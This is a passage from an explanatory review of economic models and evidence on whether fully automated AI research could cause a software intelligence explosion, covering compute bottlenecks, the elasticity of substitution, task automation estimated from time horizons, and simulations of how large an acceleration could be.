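*Labor's share* is the percentage by which research effort rises when labor rises by 1 percent. With equal weights, it starts at one half. If AI does all the thinking, labor grows in step with algorithmic efficiency, and the growth rate keeps rising only while labor's share times r, the returns to research, is above 1. When σ is below 1, labor's share falls toward zero as the number of researchers grows, so this condition eventually fails however large r is.

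After that, research effort barely changes and the feedback exponent drops back toward 1 − β, its value for a human workforce of constant size. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the same result. With σ below 1 and compute fixed, growth can explode only if β is negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as research advances. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

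How much efficiency rises before growth stops accelerating depends on σ. In an example with equal weights, λ of 0.6 and β of 0.2, which make r equal to 3, complementarity makes the acceleration both short and weak. If σ is 0.5, growth stops accelerating once efficiency has doubled, when the growth rate is only 3 percent above its starting level. If σ is 0.83, it stops accelerating once efficiency has risen 32-fold, when the growth rate is 19 percent above its starting level. If σ is 0.91, the corresponding figures are about a thousandfold and 40 percent.

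Automation might also add a great deal of labor at once. If it multiplied labor by a thousand and σ were 0.83, research effort would rise tenfold. But labor's share would drop from 50 to 20 percent, and further acceleration would require an r of about 5, so the lab would get a large one-time speed-up and then slow down.

A lab could delay reaching this limit by moving chips from running AI researchers to running experiments. As algorithms improve, the same number of AI researchers need less inference compute, which frees chips for experiments. If the lab started with half its research chips on each use, this could at most double its experimental compute, so the limit would be higher but would still exist. Tadepalli leaves to future work a full account of how developers would divide their compute, and his condition for an explosion doesn't include experimental compute.

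These results assume that σ stays constant. If labor and compute were substitutes at first and became complements later, growth could accelerate for a while and then stall.

### How much of research is compute

Even if σ is 1, which means there is no ceiling, growth may not accelerate on fixed compute. In a Cobb-Douglas function, labor's share is always 1 − γ, where γ is the weight on compute, so growth accelerates only if (1 − γ) × r is above 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill put γ at about two thirds, so r must exceed 3. Multiplying their estimates of r by one third gives 0.63 for language models (down from 1.89) and 0.42 for computer vision (down from 1.26). For language models, only the very top of the range stays above 1, at 1.07.

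They infer compute's weight from OpenAI's budget. If a company could get more research by moving a dollar from chips to salaries, it would presumably do so. In competitive markets, an input's share of spending should therefore equal its weight in the formula. In 2024, OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute's share was 59 percent. Counting only research staff, including their equity, and using a broader definition of research spending together raise the share to about 75 percent. The midpoint of these two estimates is about two thirds.

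Other companies' accounts show similar shares. Epoch AI collected the following figures for 2025, in millions of dollars. The last column shows research compute as a share of the two costs combined.

| Company | Research compute | Staff | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full year | 4,100 | 2,900 (with other costs) | 59% |
| MiniMax, first nine months | 142 | 48 | 75% |
| Z.ai, first half | 183 | 72 | 72% |

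The figures are rough. Counting the final training runs of released models as research compute makes the shares too high, and counting the costs of staff who don't do research makes them too low. The Anthropic figures come from press reports.

The figure for OpenAI is the least certain. According to Epoch AI, its 2024 spending was reported as $3 billion for "compute to train models" and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", and it isn't clear what the split means. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put OpenAI's total research and development compute that year at about $5 billion, of which only about a tenth went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. If all of the rest counts as experimental compute, and staff cost only the $700 million in salaries,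 compute's share is 87 percent and returns fall more than sevenfold instead of threefold. Including equity in staff costs would lower compute's share.

The weakest step is inferring the weights on researchers and compute from what companies spend on them. A company might buy chips now because it expects to need them later, or hire slowly because it can't train new staff faster. In either case, its budget wouldn't be a reliable measure of what each input contributes. One critic of such calculations guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would make progress 1.5 times as fast, while doubling its chips would make it only 1.18 times as fast. Those guesses imply a weight on compute of about 30 percent, in which case r would only have to exceed 1.4 for growth to be hyperbolic.

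Small changes in the share of software progress attributed to labor can reverse a forecast. Forethought estimates the returns to research at 1.2, assuming that labor accounts for half of software progress. If labor accounts for one third, the same calculation gives 0.8.

Compute also affects how we measure past returns. Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate, in which OpenAI's compute grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year, its staff at 0.85 and efficiency at 1.1. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth alone gives an r of 1.29. Dividing it by a weighted average of compute and staff growth gives 0.96, because this attributes some of the efficiency growth to compute. Holding compute fixed in the future then reduces r to 0.32. An estimate that counts only people needs both of these separate corrections.

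### Estimates from factories

Skeptics have usually taken their estimates of σ from other industries. Davidson quotes a post from Epoch AI that cites an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in US manufacturing. According to the post, a σ that low would end a software-only explosion before efficiency improved tenfold. The example above, with an r of 3, gives a similar result: at a σ of 0.71, growth stops accelerating after a 5.7-fold gain. Estimates for other parts of the economy imply values of σ between about 0.45 and 0.87, and ceilings between about 2 and 100.

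Davidson gives several reasons to doubt that these numbers apply to AI research. One is that the ratio of labor to capital in such studies typically varies by a factor of about two, while a software intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The values of σ that matter most are hard to tell apart even after a tenfold change, as the table of ceilings shows. This makes it hard to justify using the manufacturing figure as a forecast, and equally hard to justify assuming a σ of 1.

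The factory studies also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. The median answer was six times. If that is right, better researchers alone could exceed the ceiling of 5.7 that a σ of 0.71 implies. The estimate is a guess by eight people about a situation none of them has seen, but unlike the factory studies, it concerns the effect of better researchers.

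AI research also offers more room to choose experiments well than a washing machine factory does. Researchers could test ideas on smaller models, stop failing runs early and tune every part of the software. Davidson adds that progress needs only one route that doesn't depend heavily on compute, such as better scaffolds or better data, and that a lab would switch to whichever route made the best use of its researchers. For these reasons, he considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, and expects σ to be between 0.83 and 1.

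Davidson's argument about the long run is less convincing. Jones has suggested that labor and capital are complements in the short run because firms are stuck with their existing methods. Over decades, he suggests, firms invent methods that suit the new mix of inputs, which brings σ close to 1. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks. But they may need experiments to find out which new research methods work, and faster thinking wouldn't shorten those experiments.

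He also mentions a thought experiment, which he credits to Ryan Greenblatt, in which a vast number of AI researchers do the arithmetic of a neural network in their heads, so that labor replaces compute completely. This shows that a ceiling isn't logically necessary when labor is unlimited. It doesn't help a lab with a fixed stock of chips, because the AI researchers run on chips too, and doing the arithmetic in their heads would use far more compute than running the neural network experiment directly.

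### An estimate from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They collected 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing was becoming much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If labor and compute are good substitutes, a company should respond to that change by buying a lot more compute for each researcher. A company that minimizes its costs will follow

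ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

where H is the number of employees, w is their pay and p is the price of compute. A σ of 2 means that when pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises by 2 percent.

This *compute version* gives a σ of 2.58. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the underlying data. At this σ, with equal weights on labor and compute, a thousand times the labor would raise research effort about 330-fold even if compute stayed fixed, so fixed compute would hardly restrain an explosion.

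As frontier models grow, experiments may also have to grow to provide useful information about them. To account for this, Whitfill and Wu also estimated a *frontier-experiments version*, in which K in the production function is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. This number is proportional to the company's research compute divided by its training compute. The estimated σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 (0.42 after allowing for errors in the data). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of experiments grows with them.

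The two versions conflict because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. Since compute was getting cheaper, this suggests that they were substituting it for researchers. But training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. Companies paid the higher price anyway, which suggests that they couldn't easily replace experiments with more researchers.

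| Sample or method | σ, compute version | σ, frontier-experiments version |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

The standard errors in brackets allow for errors in the data. In the last row, the compute version has a σ of 0.89, which makes labor and compute complements, although the estimate is less than one standard error below 1. This doesn't support Whitfill and Wu's description of the results as qualitatively similar in every test. The estimate for 2020 onward is also not clearly above 1.

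The data on research compute are a bigger problem. AI companies rarely publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu estimated each company's training compute and multiplied it by one third in every year, based on a press report that OpenAI spent three times as much on training as on research in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute, so assuming a fixed ratio makes that number constant. All the variation in experiments per employee then comes from the number of employees. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the frontier-experiments estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed a lot.

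Later evidence makes the one-third figure look doubtful. Denain and Wu, the second of whom also worked on the σ estimates, found that final training runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, 12.3 percent of Z.ai's and 22.6 percent of MiniMax's. OpenAI therefore spent about nine times as much on everything else as on final runs. The comparison is inexact because a dollar usually buys less computation in experiments than in final training, which keeps the chips busier. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the σ estimates would not change, but nobody has shown that this factor stayed constant from 2014 to 2024.

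One commenter on an earlier version pointed out that the method implied about $30 million of research compute at OpenAI in 2024, when the company is known to have spent at least $1 billion. Another doubted that fast-growing companies minimize costs as the method requires, since they may get bulk discounts on chips and can absorb only so many new employees a year. The estimates also treat all labor as identical, so they can't show whether smarter or faster researchers would need fewer experiments. Because of these problems, the study provides little evidence about the size of σ, but it does show that the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models.

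### Whether experiments get cheaper

Davidson points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab with a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many experiments with models of a given capability. It can also run twice as many AI researchers. In the standard formula, doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever the value of σ, so the ceiling disappears and the condition for acceleration is again that r exceeds 1.

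This is the most important reply to the compute objection because it holds even if thinking can't replace experiments. It does require the compute needed per experiment to fall as fast as the compute needed to run an AI researcher. If each 1 percent gain in efficiency reduces the compute per experiment by only half a percent, and σ is below 1, the supply of experiments eventually limits progress, and r must exceed 2 for growth to be hyperbolic. Running an AI researcher is mostly inference, whereas many experiments are small training runs, so there is no strong reason to expect the two compute requirements to fall together.

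The skeptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments are useful. Suppose such an experiment takes 1 percent of the compute of the largest training run. Better algorithms make both the experiment and the training run more effective. If a lab uses that gain to build a more capable model, it also needs to experiment on correspondingly more capable models, so it can run only as many experiments as before.

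Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments. He also argues that the objection implies a past slowdown that didn't happen. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If such experiments were a tight bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

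A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an online copy of the same piece, noted that the world total may be the wrong measure. A single company that raised its spending on each model from $1 million to $100 million could have raised its spending on experiments by the same factor, and still run 500 experiments at a thousandth of full scale. The spending figures for 2024 show that OpenAI, at least, was not short of experiments. The $4.5 billion that didn't go to final runs could have paid for about 900 experiments, each at 1 percent of those runs' combined cost. History is therefore compatible with a need for near-frontier experiments, provided that companies kept running enough of them.

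A lab could also stop training more capable models for a while and use better algorithms to train equally capable ones with less compute. Its near-frontier experiments would then need less compute as efficiency improved, and the feedback could continue. The lab would have a growing number of AI researchers, but they would be no more capable than before until it used its more efficient methods to train a better model. Algorithms that show their advantage only at large scale would limit this strategy, since small experiments would miss them.

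### What past growth in compute shows

In the comments on Davidson's piece, Greenblatt argued that the history of AI is hard to reconcile with a low σ. Compute for experiments has varied by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, while human labor on frontier research has grown by perhaps three or four. The formula treats the two inputs symmetrically, so there should also be a limit to what more compute can achieve without enough labor.

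Suppose research spending was split evenly between labor and compute in 2012, and that compute then grew 100-million-fold and labor a thousandfold. If the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) were 0.71, compute's share of spending would have fallen to about 1 percent. In fact, AI companies spend more on research compute than on staff.

One reply in the thread was that compute also became far cheaper, so companies would have bought more of it per researcher even if the two inputs were complements. That could explain the larger quantity, but with σ below 1, compute's share of the budget should still have shrunk. Another reply was that better tools or other changes that headcounts don't measure may have made labor more effective, so the real imbalance between compute and labor is smaller.

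Davidson accepted Greenblatt's point about raw compute and moved further toward a σ above 0.83. He thought the point was weaker against the frontier-experiments version, because the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run has not grown by orders of magnitude and may have shrunk a little. He guessed that labor had grown about a hundredfold over the decade, but only tenfold after allowing for duplication and less able recruits. At a σ of 0.71, a tenfold rise in labor relative to experiments reduces labor's share from 50 to 28 percent. Experiments would be scarcer than before, but extra researchers would still be useful, which he found roughly realistic.

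Greenblatt's other argument applies to both versions. He considers a hypothetical company with all of OpenAI's resources, but whose researchers think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. He expects this company to make progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. If so, a company whose employees were ten times faster than OpenAI's and all as good as OpenAI's best should progress perhaps ten times faster, unless the returns to better researchers happen to run out at exactly the current human level. Davidson thinks this is probably the best argument against the frontier-experiments version. A skeptic would have to argue that extra chips would be useless to the slow company because its staff couldn't write enough experiments to fill them. Davidson doubts this, since even slow researchers could set up automated searches.

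The symmetry is suggestive, but it could fail without any coincidence. Companies hire until another researcher is no longer worth the cost, so they should be near the point where labor and compute both matter. We would expect cutting researchers from that point to slow progress sharply, and adding researchers to speed it up by less. The curve could flatten gradually, as it does in every row of the table where σ is below 1.

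Tamay Besiroglu drew the opposite lesson from history. He observed that software has improved at close to the rate hardware has scaled, both before and after the rise of deep learning and in other kinds of software too, and took this as evidence that the two are complements. If progress depended mainly on researchers' ideas, there would be no obvious reason for it to keep pace with hardware. But the pattern could also arise because money and talent flow into a field's hardware and software at the same time, or because growing compute may lead researchers to look for algorithms that exploit it. Davidson replied that it is very hard to say how much each input contributed when both were rising together. Besiroglu's pattern is some reason to expect slower progress on fixed compute, but it is consistent with both a σ of 0.8 and a σ of 1 with a heavy weight on compute.

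Some limits on research speed don't depend on the number of chips. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, stresses how hard it is to divide, coordinate and recombine research. If experiments took less compute, a lab could run more of them at once, but some would still have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

### Fixed and growing compute

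Davidson puts the chance that a software intelligence explosion happens despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 percent. He defines such an explosion as a gain of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute in under a year, with no new hardware. At the recent pace of threefold growth a year, that gain would take more than ten years, so progress would have to average at least ten times that pace.

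With equal weights, a σ of 0.71 rules this out, because research effort can't exceed 5.7 times its starting level. A σ of 0.83 allows it, but a tenfold increase in research effort takes about a thousand times the labor, and ideas would get harder to find in the meantime. Davidson argues that values between 0.83 and 1 make little difference until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. Under the formula, they seem to matter sooner, since with a thousand times the labor, research effort is already three times as high with a σ of 1 as with 0.83.

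In practice, compute is growing. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If labor and raw compute are complements and AI labor becomes abundant, research effort grows only as fast as experimental compute, and efficiency eventually grows at r times that rate. If experimental compute tripled every year, efficiency would grow about 3.7-fold a year with an r of 1.2 and 2.5-fold with an r of 0.83. Both rates are close to recent estimates of algorithmic progress. In that case, full automation would cause a one-time jump in the pace of research, after which efficiency would grow exponentially at a rate that depended on how quickly the company could add chips.

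## Whether tasks that AI cannot do would hold research back

Even a lab with plenty of chips could still need people for some of its research. Erdil and Besiroglu's arithmetic implies that the lab can never go more than ten times as fast as before if a tenth of the work stays human and the steps must happen in order.

However, the limit rises as AI learns to do more of the tasks. If AI learns to do half of the remaining tenth, the limit rises from tenfold to twentyfold. The outcome depends on whether AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

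### Weak links

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They build on the economist William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly take up more of it. Economic growth didn't accelerate even though the fastest computer of 2016 did more than a hundred billion times as many calculations per second as a code-breaking machine of 1943.

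In one model of research, new ideas come from many tasks that complement one another. Automating one batch of tasks makes research more productive but doesn't raise its long-run growth rate, because the people doing the other tasks then limit progress. If a thousand researchers cover a hundred tasks, there are ten per task, and once machines do half the tasks, there are twenty per remaining task. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the number of researchers per remaining task grows exponentially, and the stock of ideas can too, without any new researchers. When tasks are complements, growth explodes in this model only if machines do all of them.

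Aghion and colleagues treat the pace of automation as given, but in AI research it would depend on how fast AI improved. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, contrasts two recent models. In Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's model, human labor improves slowly and holds growth back. In the model by Tom Davidson and colleagues, growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues cite Davidson's model as indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion, although the model covers hardware as well as software. They concede that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

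### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli applies the task model to an AI lab with a fixed human staff and a fixed stock of chips for running AI researchers. He separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. Each 1 percent rise in the level of AI technology raises efficiency by η percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. Growth becomes self-sustaining and hyperbolic if, and only if, both of these hold:

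- Efficiency condition: λη > β
- Capability condition: λμ > (1 − σ)β

Here λ and β are the duplication and idea-difficulty parameters, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which he assumes is below 1. The second condition is new, but the first is the familiar requirement that r exceeds 1 if the level of technology is measured by efficiency itself, which makes η equal to 1.

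A made-up lab with 1,000 human researchers shows why it needs both. The table uses Tadepalli's formula and his baseline σ of 0.61 to give the lab's total research capacity, measured in human researchers.

| Researchers that the lab's compute can replace | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 4,200 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 90,000 | 5,400 | 64,000 | 91,000 |
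| Unlimited | 5,900 | 370,000 | 130 million |

If AI can do only half the tasks, research capacity cannot exceed the equivalent of 5,900 researchers, however efficient algorithms become, because 1,000 people still have to do the other half. If there is only enough compute to replace 9,000 researchers, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90 to 99 percent adds no capacity, because the lab still has 10,000 researchers' worth of labor in total, spread over more tasks. As ideas get harder to find, a workforce of that fixed size makes slower and slower progress.

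In the long run, the slower of the two kinds of progress determines whether growth accelerates. In this model, the human share of the research shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. An explosion therefore doesn't require full automation, provided that the human share shrinks fast enough.

How much the remaining human tasks limit research depends heavily on σ. With 90 percent of tasks automated, a lab could gain at most a factor of about 370 if σ is 0.61, but only 10 if σ is zero, the same limit as when the steps must happen in order. If σ is above zero, the lab can partly make up for scarce human work by doing more automated work. For example, it might try a hundred variants of an idea instead of asking an expert to choose the best one.

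### From time horizons to automated tasks

Efficiency has published estimates, but nobody outside the labs has a full list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Researchers at Anthropic sorted the company's model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI had automated each one, but they published only totals. Tadepalli instead infers the automated share from METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that an AI model completes half the time. He does this in three steps:

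1. He ranks research tasks by how long a skilled person needs for them, and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer.
2. He counts tasks by the hours they take, so the automated share is the share of all working hours that people would spend on tasks shorter than the horizon.
3. He assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of length reduces the hours in still longer tasks by the same proportion. The tail index, k, determines that proportion.

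His estimate of k is 1.31, so each doubling of the time horizon automates 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60 percent, of the remaining human work. If people still had to do half the research when the horizon was four hours, they would do about 20 percent at eight hours, 8 percent at 16 hours and 3 percent at 32 hours.

On METR's tasks, the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs. He leaves out the larger runs because an explosion on fixed hardware couldn't rely on them. At that rate, the human share of research shrinks by about 69 percent a year. Given how quickly research staffs were growing, the capability condition requires the share to shrink by only about 28 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second, with both expressed as continuous rates, gives *capability returns* of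 3.45, and anything above 1 satisfies the condition.

He then drew random values for all six inputs from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Capability returns had a 95 percent range of 0.60 to 8.22 and exceeded 1 in 85 percent of draws. Both conditions held in 49 percent of draws, only the capability condition in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. The efficiency condition often failed when the capability condition held because his estimate of efficiency returns, 1.07, is so close to the threshold.

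The 49 percent is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different share. He says it is not the probability of an explosion. The headline capability return of 3.45 also makes capability look safer than the simulation does. The median return across the draws is only 2.01, largely because his baseline values for k and σ are both well above the middle of their ranges.

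### How secure the capability estimate is

Tadepalli fitted the tail index to only 15 METR tasks, those that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours. METR's suite has 31 tasks estimated to take at least eight hours, but people have completed only five of them under timed conditions. Chan and colleagues report that the best AI systems already complete research tasks that take experts hours to days, so the forecast depends on task lengths for which there is little or no data.

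The curve is an approximation even within the measured range. Tasks longer than four hours account for 74 percent of the hours in the sample, and tasks longer than eight hours account for 37 percent. Doubling the length of task AI can do from four hours to eight therefore removes half of the remaining work, not the 60 percent the curve predicts. If Tadepalli starts the fit at one hour instead of four, k falls to 0.52 and each doubling automates only about 30 percent of the remaining work.

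No one has estimated σ for research tasks either. Tadepalli takes the value 0.61 from *GATE*, which calls its treatment of human and AI labor "quite simplified" because it represents it with a single constant. Capability returns would fall from 3.45 to about 1.3 if σ were zero, or to about 1.4 if k were 0.52. The condition would still hold with either change alone, but it would fail with both, because capability returns would then be only about 0.5.

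Two other datasets give a similar or higher k. The first covers 246 issues that experienced programmers worked on in their own open-source projects and gives 1.87. However, the researchers had asked for issues that would take at most two hours, which excluded much of the longer work. The other covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations and gives 1.34, but few of those tasks resemble AI research.

METR chose its tasks to test AI, so their lengths don't show how a lab's researchers spend their time. The tasks are also scored automatically, have a clear scope and need little outside context. METR rates them on 16 features that make real work messy, and the average task has about three of them. If AI improves more slowly at messy work, the human share of research will shrink more slowly than the time horizon suggests.

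A task's length may also be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. A senior researcher might need only an hour to decide which of five projects should get the lab's chips, and an AI that can program for a week might still choose badly. The evidence on this kind of judgment is mixed. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work, but that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

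Checking the results could be the last human task. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI does 99 percent of the work, the remaining 1 percent, essential human oversight, would prevent a singularity. That follows if the 1 percent never shrinks and nothing can replace it. Even then, in the simple case where tasks are done one after another, the lab could become up to a hundred times faster, so the argument counts against endless acceleration but still allows a very large speed-up.

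Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, so accounting for a shortage of experiments could only lower the share of draws with an explosion. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model also leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgment, which could raise that share. The model treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task, and data on the cost of reaching a fixed test score would miss most of such a gain.

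The estimate is still useful because it shows how quickly the human share would have to shrink, and that rate is not extreme. But it supports optimism about capability only if AI takes over long, messy tasks about as fast as it has taken over short, tidy ones.

### When AI runs out of improvements within its reach

In the standard research equation, more AI researchers always speed up progress. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, doubt that this describes current AI systems. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. An AI agent, meaning a system that works through a task on its own, is like a robot that picks quickly but can reach only the lower branches. People are slower but can reach the whole tree. The share of apples left on the tree is

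h × e^(−a − b) + (1 − h) × e^(−a)

where h is the share that the robot can reach, a is the search effort by people and b is the search effort by robots. However large b becomes, it affects only the first term. Suppose there are 100 apples, 40 of them within the robot's reach, and people have already picked half the apples at every height. The robot can pick the remaining 20 low apples, but it will never get the 30 higher up, and a second robot of the same height would find nothing to do.

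Each new generation of AI then produces a one-time jump in progress. The lab spends first on agents, which are cheap, and returns to human researchers once the agents yield few further gains. For a given effort, the researchers still find the same percentage of the remaining improvements, so the agents have advanced the lab's work without permanently speeding it up. Frequent model releases could make these jumps look like smooth growth.

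Each jump can also lead to more jumps, because better algorithms produce agents that can reach higher. Suppose each apple adds 2 centimeters to the robot's height. If there are 60 apples per meter of tree just above its reach, growing 10 centimeters gives it 6 new apples, which add 12 centimeters. Each gain is larger than the last, so progress sustains itself. With 40 apples per meter, the same 10 centimeters give it 4 new apples, which add only 8 centimeters, and progress dies out unless people pick some of the higher apples. The outcome depends on how many undiscovered improvements are just beyond what AI can find today, which nobody has measured.

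Cunningham and Shetty's evidence, from spring 2026 and earlier, shows agents finding real but shallow improvements. Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to the training code for a small language model over two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut training time by about 11 percent. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, an AI-assisted entry saved about 1.2 percent of training time by replacing slow loops with library calls, and another saved 0.9 percent by combining two chip operations. Muon, a new optimizer that people invented, saved 21 percent, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it.

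The contest is weaker evidence than it appears from those figures, which compare typical AI contributions with one of the best human ones. Many human records were shallow too, and one 8 percent gain came from upgrading a software package. Estimates of how much the agents can achieve are also imprecise. Cunningham and Shetty put it at about a week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another. They stress that gains from separate runs can't simply be added together, so running an agent twice doesn't produce two weeks' worth of progress.

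The model also assumes a hard boundary between improvements that an agent can find and those it can't. In practice, agents might occasionally find a difficult improvement after many attempts, and a human discovery can create new easy improvements for them to find. Cunningham and Shetty set the second effect aside and call their model of self-improvement a proof of concept. Tadepalli points out that they also assume AI labor is abundant, so efficiency plays no part in the result. In both models, adding copies of an AI can't indefinitely make up for tasks it can't do.

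### Progress on some algorithms and not others

Agents will probably be able to do more in some parts of AI development than in others. Cunningham and Shetty expect them to do well on prompts and scaffolds, where they can test an idea cheaply. Pretraining is harder because finding out whether a change works at full scale takes a long, expensive run.

Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a growth spurt that later stalls. Suppose a system needs two processes that each use half of its compute. If AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient, the system becomes only about twice as efficient, since the other process still uses as much compute as before. While the first process still uses a large share of the compute, progress could meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Once that share became small, progress would slow unless AI also learned to improve the second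 process.

They also distinguish the *narrow* capabilities that help AI find better algorithms from the *broad* capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so an AI that is poor at law or nursing could still set off an acceleration in algorithmic efficiency if it were good enough at AI research. Chan and colleagues give reasons to expect companies to automate AI research among the first kinds of work: it is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and AI companies know their own workflows in detail.

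By the same reasoning, an acceleration in AI research might not spread. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimization problems, and Cunningham and colleagues think more scaling might be enough for them to beat people at algorithm design too, but not at practical work where data are scarce. They expect a narrow acceleration to include much of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and say it might eventually spill over into other fields. Until that happened, the growth of algorithmic efficiency would depend on which capability researchers held fixed. The compute needed to reach a given score in programming could fall hyperbolically while the compute needed to match a good biologist hardly fell.

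## How large and how long an acceleration could be

A feedback exponent above 1 means that progress accelerates, but it doesn't determine how fast progress is at the start, how sharply it speeds up or how soon it reaches a limit. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought built a simulation to estimate the total effect. It starts when an AI company deploys a system that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. It assumes that the company's stock of chips then stays the same and that nobody pauses the work to understand it or check that it is safe.

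The simulation measures AI progress in years at the recent pace. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from more compute and half from better software, meaning everything except compute. They say software has doubled when its improvements help research as much as doubling the number of AI researchers would, and they assume this has recently happened every three months. A year of AI progress at the recent pace therefore equals eight software doublings, four from software and the equivalent of four from compute. To deliver three such years of progress in one year, software alone would have to double 24 times, which is six times its recent pace.

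### The three inputs

The first input is the *initial speed-up*, the factor by which software progress jumps when AI takes over the research. One of Davidson and Houlden's estimates assumes 30 times as many researchers, thinking 30 times as fast. They again give labor a weight of one half, and set the duplication parameter at 0.6. The extra researchers then multiply the rate of progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8. Faster thinking causes no duplication, so it multiplies the rate by 30^0.5, or 5.5, for a combined speed-up of about 15. Surveys of AI researchers gave 10, 21 or 28, depending on how the question was asked. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower range, from 2 to 32 with a median of 8, because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

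The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labor and compute. With the manufacturing figure of 0.71, the ceiling on research effort would be slightly below the sixfold speed-up needed for three years of progress in one year. The range for the initial speed-up therefore already includes an assumption about how much compute limits research, unless better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need.

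The second input is the returns to research, r. After adjusting for fixed compute, they put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

The third input is the distance to the limits of software, and it involves the most guesswork. Davidson and Houlden use an estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations, and assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28. Matching human learning would then make training about 10,000 times as efficient, with a range of 100 to a million. Further gains are possible because human learning isn't optimal. People don't live long enough to see all the data their brains could learn from (worth a factor of 10 to 100,000), much of what they learn is irrelevant to AI research (3 to 10), and better teaching material would help (3 to 300). Davidson and Houlden add four more factors, including the physical constraints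 on brains and the slowness of communicating through language.

The factors multiply to between 10^4 and 10^14. Davidson and Houlden reduce the top of that range to 10^10 because they may have counted some gains twice. The total room for improvement is then between 10^6-fold and 10^16-fold. Effective compute has recently risen about tenfold a year, so they treat this as 6 to 16 years of ordinary AI progress.

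The worry about double counting is justified, since Gundlach and colleagues found that real improvements overlap a great deal when combined in one model. The historical record doesn't help much in estimating the limits, because the largest gain in training efficiency that Davidson and Houlden cite is about a hundredfold over three years, for models at the level of GPT-2. The limits could be much less than six years of progress away, or much more than sixteen.

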